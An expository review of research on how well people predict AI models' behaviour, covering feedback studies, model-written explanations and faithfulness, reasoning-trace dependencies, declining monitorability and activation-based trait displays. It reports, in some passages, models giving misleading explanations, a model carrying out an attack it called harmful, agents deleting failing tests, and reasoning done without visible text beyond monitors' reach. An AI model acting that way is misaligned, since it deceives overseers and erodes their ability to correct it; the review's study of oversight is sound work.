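Here f is a model, x′ is a question a person has seen it answer, and x is one they haven't. The value b is the person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer x correctly. If someone gives a model a 70% chance of solving an algebra problem, then lowers it to 40% after watching the model get a long division wrong, b is now 0.4.

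Vafa and colleagues measured b in a survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used language-model benchmarks, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. The researchers didn't name a model, so respondents could rely only on the one answer and their general beliefs about AI.

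In a pilot survey with randomly paired questions, most estimates didn't change. The researchers therefore trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and used more of those. On new pairs, BERT scored 0.81 at separating those that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether the observed model's first answer was right scored 0.60. People's inferences therefore depend on the content of the questions in a fairly regular way. BERT's predictions also suggest that a wrong answer is more likely to change someone's mind than a right one.

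People can draw consistent inferences from a model's behaviour and still be wrong. Respondents who saw a correct answer about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that the model could recognise a clearly immoral act. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 answered the Hume question correctly but failed on a question about a stabbing and a parent who took away a child's games. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed on an almost identical one.

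### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model can match or beat another on every question and still do worse in practice, because people choose what to use it for. The table adds invented numbers to their example of two models that answer mathematics questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 arithmetic questions | All right | All right |
| 30 questions on single-variable calculus | All wrong | All wrong |
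| 30 questions on multivariable calculus | All wrong | All right |
| What the user concludes after a few tries | It can only do arithmetic | It can do all mathematics |
| Right answers in use | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 30 |

The user's conclusion about model B is natural, since a person who can do multivariable calculus can almost always do single-variable calculus. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses five, the user gains 40 points with model A and loses 80 with model B. Model B scores lower than model A whenever a wrong answer loses more points than a right one gains. A user who knew exactly what model B could do would have gained 70 points with it.

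To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues combined the answers of eight models with BERT's estimates of what people would believe. They scored each question as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. A higher α gives more weight to wrong answers and represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The researchers then divided the total by the highest possible total, so that perfect beliefs would score 1.

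For users who needed only 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. The two swapped places for users who needed 99% confidence, with Alpaca scoring best at 0.392 and GPT-4 worst at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when errors are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because they give people false confidence.

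The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores therefore suggest that people would be about as wrong about GPT-4's failures as about Alpaca's, but not that GPT-4 would do more damage in use. All eight models are also old.

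### Judging AI by what people find easy

One source of false confidence may be that people expect an AI to find the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Someone with a λ of 0 correctly judges how difficult a task is for the AI, and someone with a λ of 1 judges it exactly as they would for a person. This resembles anthropomorphic projection, but concerns what an AI can do rather than what it would choose.

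Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. A 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and about a 65% chance of solving those that people found hardest.

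Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw its marked answer to another problem, and revised their estimate. They lowered it more if ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux's figures imply that failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong lowered the estimate by only about five percentage points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. After a success, the difficulty of the problem mattered about twice as much.

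A person who can't add fractions probably can't solve equations either, but ChatGPT's failure on an easy question was no worse a sign of its ability than failure on a hard one. Participants couldn't have known this from one example, so it was reasonable for them to start by judging ChatGPT by how hard the questions are for people. It matters more whether people stop doing this once they have seen more of the model's answers.

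Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having 117 other people make 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to an AI or to a randomly chosen person. Half of the problems were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind. After each decision, participants learned whether the solver they had chosen had succeeded. At the end they chose a solver for ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

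Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest saw it presented as a "black box", which the instructions described without human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group also made the best choice less often, at 55% compared with 73%.

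This is fairly direct evidence that presenting an AI as human-like can make experience with it less useful. It supports the view that the human template misleads, at least about abilities. But each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309, presenting the AI as a black box also reduced overuse but did not make the best choice more common, perhaps because many participants misjudged which problems people find hard. Participants also had little to lose by overusing the AI, since giving it all of the last 20 problems would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

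Participants saw results only for the solver they had chosen, so those who never gave the AI easy problems couldn't find out how it did on them. Similarly, an engineer who never lets an agent access the database can't find out how well it would work there.

Strange mistakes can also put people off a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually gives useful answers. The last two answers were useless. Some participants saw misunderstandings a person might have made, while others saw odder ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, whereas advice on brands of baby food is bizarre. After the odder mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared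 with 49% after the more human ones. Only about 6 people in one group and 15 in the other went on to use the chatbot, so the effect on actual use is less certain.

### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used item response theory to study what people conclude about an AI's abilities in several subjects at once. This method from educational testing explains each result by the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Neither can be observed directly, but both can be estimated given enough results. Kelly and colleagues applied the method to people's guesses about an AI's scores to estimate how able people thought the AI was in each subject.

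In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of an AI or human partner. Two-thirds of them then learned the real scores. The researchers matched the AI and human partners for accuracy in each subject, so that differences between the estimates would mostly reflect what participants believed about AI.

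Without feedback, participants expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did on average, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Participants noticed that an AI was better at some subjects than at others, but they underestimated how much its results varied. They expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across subjects than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar. Participants paired with a less accurate AI lowered their estimates in all four subjects after the first round, even in mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

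Using humans as a template would not produce this error, because participants readily accepted that a person might know a lot about art and little about video games. They seem to have pictured AI, however, as having a single general intelligence. They also relied less on their sense of their own performance when estimating an AI's performance than when estimating another person's. This self-projection was fairly weak here, but in predictions of economic choices it was about as strong for GPT-4o as for other people.

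The feedback may also have been too limited to correct them. Each participant saw only four scores for each subject, and a score out of 12 doesn't show which questions the AI got wrong.

### Practice with feedback on every case

Practice helped much more in an older experiment. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to predict how Vicki, a model that answered questions about images, would behave. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. The first 50 were for practice, and workers in the feedback group learned after each prediction what Vicki had done. Everyone then made predictions for the other 50 without feedback.

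Workers who received no feedback correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed 62.66% of the time, only slightly better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting success. Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 percentage points, to about 76%. Other workers had to predict Vicki's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%.

Vicki's habits were easy to see. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed. When someone asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the most prominent colour in the picture, even if the object wasn't there.

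Some of the improvement may have come from learning averages. A worker who found that Vicki usually failed on one question could predict failure every time and do well without being able to tell which cases Vicki would get right. This can't fully explain the improvement in predicting exact answers, because always giving Vicki's most common answer to the question would have been right 31.43% of the time, and workers with feedback did much better.

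*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the study, also compares two experts who predicted a model's failures without feedback. A researcher who specialised in this kind of model was 80% accurate, while a computer vision researcher from outside the specialty was 60% accurate. The comparison involves only two people, but it fits the idea that knowing a particular kind of system helps more than knowing about AI in general.

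### Why practice helped with Vicki

The table compares the designs. Vicki and the version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux used stayed the same throughout. Kelly and colleagues chose language models separately for each subject, so the AI partner in their experiment may have been more than one system.

| Experiment | What people saw | Feedback | What the errors depended on | What people predicted |
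|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | One answer | None on predictions | Varied between models | An answer to another question, often in a different subject |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, single example | One marked answer | None on predictions | Not on human difficulty | An answer to a hard problem |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, 60 decisions | Up to 60 results | After each decision, for the chosen solver only | Not on the labelled difficulty | Which solver would do better on more problems of the same kinds |
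| Kelly and colleagues | 16 scores, each for 12 questions | After each set | Partly on the subject | The score on a new set |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 50 images with one question | After each image | Visible features of the question and image | Results for 50 new images with the same question |

Feedback alone can't explain why Vicki was easier to learn, because people also received feedback in two of the other experiments. The workers who practised on Vicki could connect each mistake with an image, and they had to generalise only to new images with the same question. The experiments differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference mattered most. They do suggest that exposure helps when people see the results of many similar cases and something visible separates the failures from the successes.

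An engineer who reviews an agent's repairs every morning gets similar practice with failing tests, but not with rare misbehaviour. Vicki was wrong about 42% of the time, so 50 practice images would typically include about 20 failures. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of sessions, an engineer who watches 50 sessions has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

### Studies of newer models and agents

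As models improve, their failures may also become harder to learn. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) looked for failure patterns worth teaching in 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each required. It looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who had learned GPT-3.5-turbo's weaknesses would have had to start again with GPT-4o.

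Stringham and colleagues also tested whether people could learn from descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Twenty people decided whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of a set of multiple-choice questions, studied the descriptions, and then answered again. Eighteen became better at judging when the model would fail. This is encouraging for overseers, because reading a summary takes much less time than watching hundreds of cases. However, participants saw the same questions both times, and there was no comparison group that answered again without studying the descriptions. The descriptions also misled people who applied them to the wrong questions. On questions about machine learning, for example, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

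An earlier study used the same descriptions and found that teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly with the model's assistance. The two results are compatible, because someone may know that a model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. An overseer in that position can at least stop the agent or ask for help.

Experience with a model seems less useful when its results aren't marked right or wrong. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work on three tasks with one of six GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Those who saw a flattering description rated the model as more intelligent than did those who saw an unflattering one. Using the model narrowed this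 gap but didn't close it.

Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of participants' work did not predict how their impressions of the model changed. The changes were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. Participants rated the model's intelligence but did not predict its behaviour, so the study can't show whether they became better at anticipating what the model would do. It does show that people can still judge a current model partly by its description after using it for three tasks.

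*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that first-time users of AI agents formed their mental models by reacting to outcomes, because the interfaces gave them few clear cues beforehand. Some misunderstood when and why they needed to take over from the agent, which is one of the main things an overseer has to judge. The study deliberately used simple tasks, and many participants were forgiving even when an agent failed.

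The theoretical paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to expect such problems to continue. Small changes in wording or formatting can determine whether a model succeeds, so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well. If overseers can't see what separates the failures from the successes, they will mainly learn the model's average performance from watching more of its attempts.

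### Learning about goals

These experiments all test predictions of a model's ability, usually whether it will get an answer right. An overseer also has to predict what an agent will try to do, and there is much less evidence on whether watching the agent helps with that. In their maze experiments, Baker and colleagues asked people to predict an alien's route but did not measure whether the predictions were accurate.

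Watching an agent can also lead people to infer the wrong goal. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched reinforcement learning agents could conclude that an agent's goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in its reward concerned safety. Watching longer will not correct this belief while the quickest route is also the safest, but the belief will lead to a wrong prediction when a dangerous short cut appears.

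Choosing better examples could help. A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) estimates what a user believes about an agent's reward and selects the demonstrations that should do most to correct those beliefs. For the agent heading for the exit, a useful demonstration would force it to choose between speed and safety. The method assumes people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is optimistic given how slowly Kelly and colleagues' participants adjusted. It also requires someone to know the correct reward in advance. That is possible for a simple navigation robot, but an engineer usually doesn't know exactly what training rewarded in a coding agent.

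Researchers could test this more directly by showing people some of GPT-4o's choices in the economic problems that He and colleagues used, then asking them to predict the rest. Seeing GPT-4o share tokens in one dictator game would probably help people predict its choices in the next, but it might mislead them about the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o rarely cooperated.

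## Whether explanations and visible reasoning improve predictions

An engineer who watches an agent raise the time limit on a failing test learns what it did, but not why. If the agent explains that the server is slow to start, the engineer can predict that the agent would not raise the limit on a faster server. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer can make such predictions.

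Researchers usually test whether explanations improve predictions in one of two ways, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, people receive a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a version of the input that differs in some details. Suppose a model rejects a 30-year-old's loan application and gives low income as the reason. Someone who believes this explanation will predict another rejection if only the age changes to 50, but may predict approval if the income doubles.

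People can often make such predictions fairly well without an explanation, so a fair test has to measure their accuracy both with and without one.

### Explanations of simple classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They pointed out that in several previous studies, including the one on Vicki, people had to predict the same cases the explanations were about, so an explanation could reveal the answer.

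Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the answers of two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the network's answers to new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then predicted the new cases again. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the network was wrong on half of them, so a student who worked out the right answer and assumed the network would give it would score only 50%.

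Separate methods, not the networks themselves, generated the explanations, and the table shows how many percentage points each method added to students' accuracy. The first two columns of changes combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the third combines both kinds of data. Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

| Method | What students saw | Film reviews | Census records | Counterfactual tests | Rating on census records |
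|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A weight for each important feature | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly always gives the same answer | +1.7 | +5.0 | +5.7 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 | +1.7 | +9.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | Edits that would change the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | +2.5 | 4.6 |
| Composite | All of the above | +3.8 | +0.3 | +7.4 | 5.1 |

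Of these improvements, only LIME's on census records and Prototype's in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so about one would probably have looked significant even if none of the methods worked. The margins of error were also around nine points either way, so a useful effect could easily have gone undetected.

Students' ratings of the explanations did not show which ones would help them make predictions. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On census records, students rated the composite explanations second highest, but these hardly improved their predictions. An overseer can likewise feel that an explanation makes sense of an agent's behavior without getting better at predicting it.

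An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one case, the network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the classification of a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so they couldn't apply it to the new version.

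### Explanations that models write themselves

A language model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's real decision process. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and measures how much it helps.

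They start by asking a model a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and recording its answer and explanation. They then take a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in no more than two features, such as age and blood pressure. A second AI model, the predictor, sees the first model's original answer and predicts its answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

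normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The predictor was wrong 30% of the time, and the explanations removed three-tenths of those errors. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives a gain of 0.30, although it is only three percentage points. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

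Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations made predictions more accurate, cutting errors by 11% to 37% on average across five predictors. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which cut errors by 35%.

Part of this improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small change in the input would change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. The two predictors that were most accurate to begin with gained only about five percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A person who already expects small changes not to affect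 the answer might also gain less.

### What a model's own explanation adds

Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the average gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In all five model families, the models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and each difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

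Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but replacement explanations from other models still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. So a predictor could have learned most of the same information from another capable model's defence of the same answer.

The remainder can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that the employee had joined recently, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the changed case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that the employee would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that the employee would leave. All five predictors were right when they had each model's own explanation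 and wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, with a rate of around 7% for the most capable models. The label is somewhat too strong, because it includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. Some errors were also unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question.

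In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

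A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly. People who state a principle usually feel some pressure to stick to it, at least when the next case follows immediately, but GPT-5.2 answered the two cases separately. Its choices fit a preference for sparing women, which its explanation didn't mention, though one pair of answers can't establish that preference. Mythos 5 was similarly inconsistent when it called an attack harmful and then carried it out.

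Explanations helped least in the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the gain there was −30%, meaning its explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap. The gap is still a concern for overseers, because predicting whether an agent will break a rule is arguably more like predicting its answer to a moral dilemma than predicting its diagnosis.

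The models also had no obvious reason to hide how they made their decisions, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would be as informative if a model had an incentive to mislead. The benefit of explanations shrank as the new case became less like the original, so an explanation of how an agent repaired one test may help people predict how it will repair the next test but not how it will move a database.

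### Whether people can use the information

The predictors in these experiments were AI models, so the results show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people can extract it. An AI model can read thousands of explanations without getting tired, and it may interpret them differently from a person.

AI predictors don't always use explanations much, either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) had AI models predict the answers of small text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time given only a description of the task and the category names. They seem mostly to have classified the text themselves, which resembles self-projection, and to have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually made little difference, even when the explanations were very different.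 In a task about identifying people's professions, predictors scored the same with explanations from two methods, although one gave words about teeth and dental qualifications as signs that someone was a dentist and the other gave words about professors and scholarship as signs that someone was not.

The gains that Mayne and colleagues found may understate how much information explanations contain if AI predictors neglect them. If AI models are better than people at finding what matters in a text, the gains may also overstate how much a human overseer would benefit.

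Hong and Roth (2026) tested people directly in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, although they used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predicted its answers to follow-up questions. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up might be about a sports car. Hong and Roth told the volunteers to predict the model's answers instead of giving their own.

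Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The scale doesn't correspond to probabilities, so we can't rule out that they were underconfident at first. If they weren't, the explanations made them overconfident.

The volunteers' comments help explain why the benefit was so small. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. In other cases, the follow-up changed something the explanation hadn't covered, much as with the "bittersweet" rule. Explanations also led some people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one volunteer concluded from GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and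 Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

The table also gives the normalized gain for the human studies. For Hase and Bansal, the accuracy without explanations is the average over all students who worked with census records.

| Explanations | Who predicted | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on census records (Hase and Bansal) | Students | 70.7% | 82.0% | 0.38 |
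| Composite on census records (Hase and Bansal) | Students | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4's own (Hong and Roth) | Volunteers | 61.4% | 63.4% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2's own (Mayne and colleagues) | AI models | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |

The studies used different tasks and models, so the table can't show that AI models are better than people at using explanations. Hong and Roth also gave their task to AI judges, whose accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. Even that comparison with people isn't exact, because the AI judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On the questions that people had answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. This low agreement is a good reason not to treat AI predictors as a substitute for human ones.

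### Which sentence of the reasoning mattered

An explanation given to a user is usually a summary, while visible reasoning is the longer text a model uses to work out its answer. Mayne and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Qwen 3 models. They found that predictors gained more from these models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, than from their reasoning, which averaged 722. The useful parts may have been harder to find in the longer text.

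In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how a model uses its reasoning. They chose a target sentence from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 simple mathematics problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else unchanged, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. The models always chose the most probable next word, so only the deletion could have caused the change.

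Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these dependencies. For each question, they read the reasoning up to the target sentence and chose which one of four earlier sentences the target depended on. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin if the correct sentence were removed.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the four options:

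| Option | Earlier sentence | Did deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints | No |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| D | A suggestion to understand the components first | No |

Deleting option B made no difference, even though B seems the obvious choice because it states that the target repeats. The likely reason is that the model could still read the length of each sprint in the problem itself. Without option C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". It had started to plan a calculation instead of listing the facts.

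Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or more experience of AI. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, so they weren't simply guessing. That option was right only about 40% of the time, which means many of them shared the same wrong idea of how the reasoning worked.

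Participants were also right more often about DeepSeek-R1 (38% of the time) than about Qwen-3 (21%, which is below chance). There were only 50 questions in total, so this difference may depend partly on which sentences the researchers happened to choose.

### Is this the dependence an overseer cares about?

Deleting sentence C changed what the model wrote next, but probably not its answer to the problem, 540 metres. An overseer would usually care more about the answer. Someone who read the reasoning about James and predicted that the model would multiply 3 by 3 by 60 would have understood everything they needed but still got the question wrong.

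Removing one sentence at a time can also miss a real cause. Suppose a coding agent writes twice that a test is out of date and then deletes the test. If either statement alone is enough to lead to the deletion, removing only one will have no effect, and the method will count neither as a cause, even though removing both might have prevented the deletion.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language under very different rules from people. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that readers are bad at guessing which sentences will affect the next one. It had no human comparison, because researchers can't delete a sentence from a person's thoughts and have the person continue without it. People also say things like "let me take this step by step" before they list the facts, and what they say next might be different if they hadn't.

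The finding matters most when someone wants to know why an agent did something. After an incident, an investigator may read the log and conclude that the agent deleted a file because of a worry it had written down. Levy and colleagues give good reason to distrust such conclusions. It would be safer to change the text and run the agent again, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they added evidence about the maintainer to Mythos 5's summary.

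Overseers who want to stop an agent in time often use its reasoning in a simpler way. If the agent writes that it will delete the failing test, an engineer can predict the deletion without knowing which earlier sentence led to it. Levy and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make that kind of prediction, so their 29% figure doesn't measure how well people can monitor an agent by reading its reasoning.

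### When models stop writing their reasoning down

People can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it out. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

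Models can now solve harder problems without any visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already noticed that Astra reasons less in visible text.

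Monitoring works best when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning. If a harmful plan takes more reasoning than the model can do without writing, some of the plan has to appear in the text, where an overseer may notice it. As models become able to do more reasoning without writing, more plans could go unwritten. The 40-minute figure is for mathematics problems, however, so it can't be converted directly into how elaborate a hidden plan to deceive could be.

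Short explanations may remain useful even if visible reasoning declines. The Gemma 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested do not write out reasoning before they answer, yet their explanations helped predictors about as much as other models' did. But an engineer who gets an explanation only after an agent has deleted a file can no longer prevent the deletion. With less reasoning to read, an engineer may also rely more on a general picture of the agent as a careful colleague, or look to other evidence, such as displays of its internal activations.

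### Human-sounding reasons

Model-written explanations can be informative and still encourage people to treat the model as human. GPT-5.2's explanation in the employee case correctly indicated that a short time at the company counted heavily in its decision. In the car case, it cited a principle, as a person might, and a reader could easily have assumed that it would follow the principle again. Similarly, option B is so tempting in the sprint problem because people used to human arguments expect the sentence containing the facts to determine the conclusion.

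This interpretation still needs testing, because none of these studies varied how human the explanations sounded. Researchers could adapt the approach of Dreyfuss and Raux, who presented the same AI as either "Morgan" or a black box. One group would read a model's reasons as first-person prose, and another would read the same reasons as a plain list of factors and weights. Both would then predict the model's answers to new cases and rate their confidence. If the human-sounding version causes overconfidence, its readers should be more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

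An engineer can test an agent's explanation by treating it as a prediction about other cases. Suppose an agent's explanation for not changing a settings file is that the user asked it not to. The engineer can copy the project, remove that request and run the agent several times. If the agent still never changes the file, the request probably wasn't the reason.

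## Whether interpretability outputs improve predictions

A network's activations are available before any explanation the model writes. Once someone has given a chatbot its instructions, software can read the activations and show a score for a trait such as flattery before the chatbot writes anything. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built such a display at MIT and tried it with 80 members of the public.

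### From activations to a trait score

The display covered eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. For each, a language model wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts. In a pair for empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and genuine care, and the other asked for detachment. The same model wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, then answered every question under every prompt, giving 400 answers per trait. Another model removed answers that didn't fit their prompts.

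The researchers averaged the activations over the compassionate answers, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a trait vector, a direction that runs from "unempathetic" to "empathetic". To score a new system prompt, they took the activation at its last token (a word or piece of a word) and projected it onto the vector:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖

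Here a is the activation, v is the trait vector and ‖v‖ is its length. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If compassionate answers average (5, 6) and detached ones (2, 2), the trait vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A prompt with activation (4, 2) scores (12 + 8) / 5 = 4. A prompt with activation (8, −1) also scores 4, because the projection measures only how far an activation extends along the vector.

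The researchers then rescaled each score against the scores of prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. If the most empathetic of these prompts scored 8, a score of 4 would become 0.5.

The method was tested on system prompts that a model wrote to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The levels explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, a little over half for sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination. So the scores mostly follow how strongly a prompt asks for a trait. The test didn't cover whether the chatbot then behaves that way.

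### What people expected from their own chatbots

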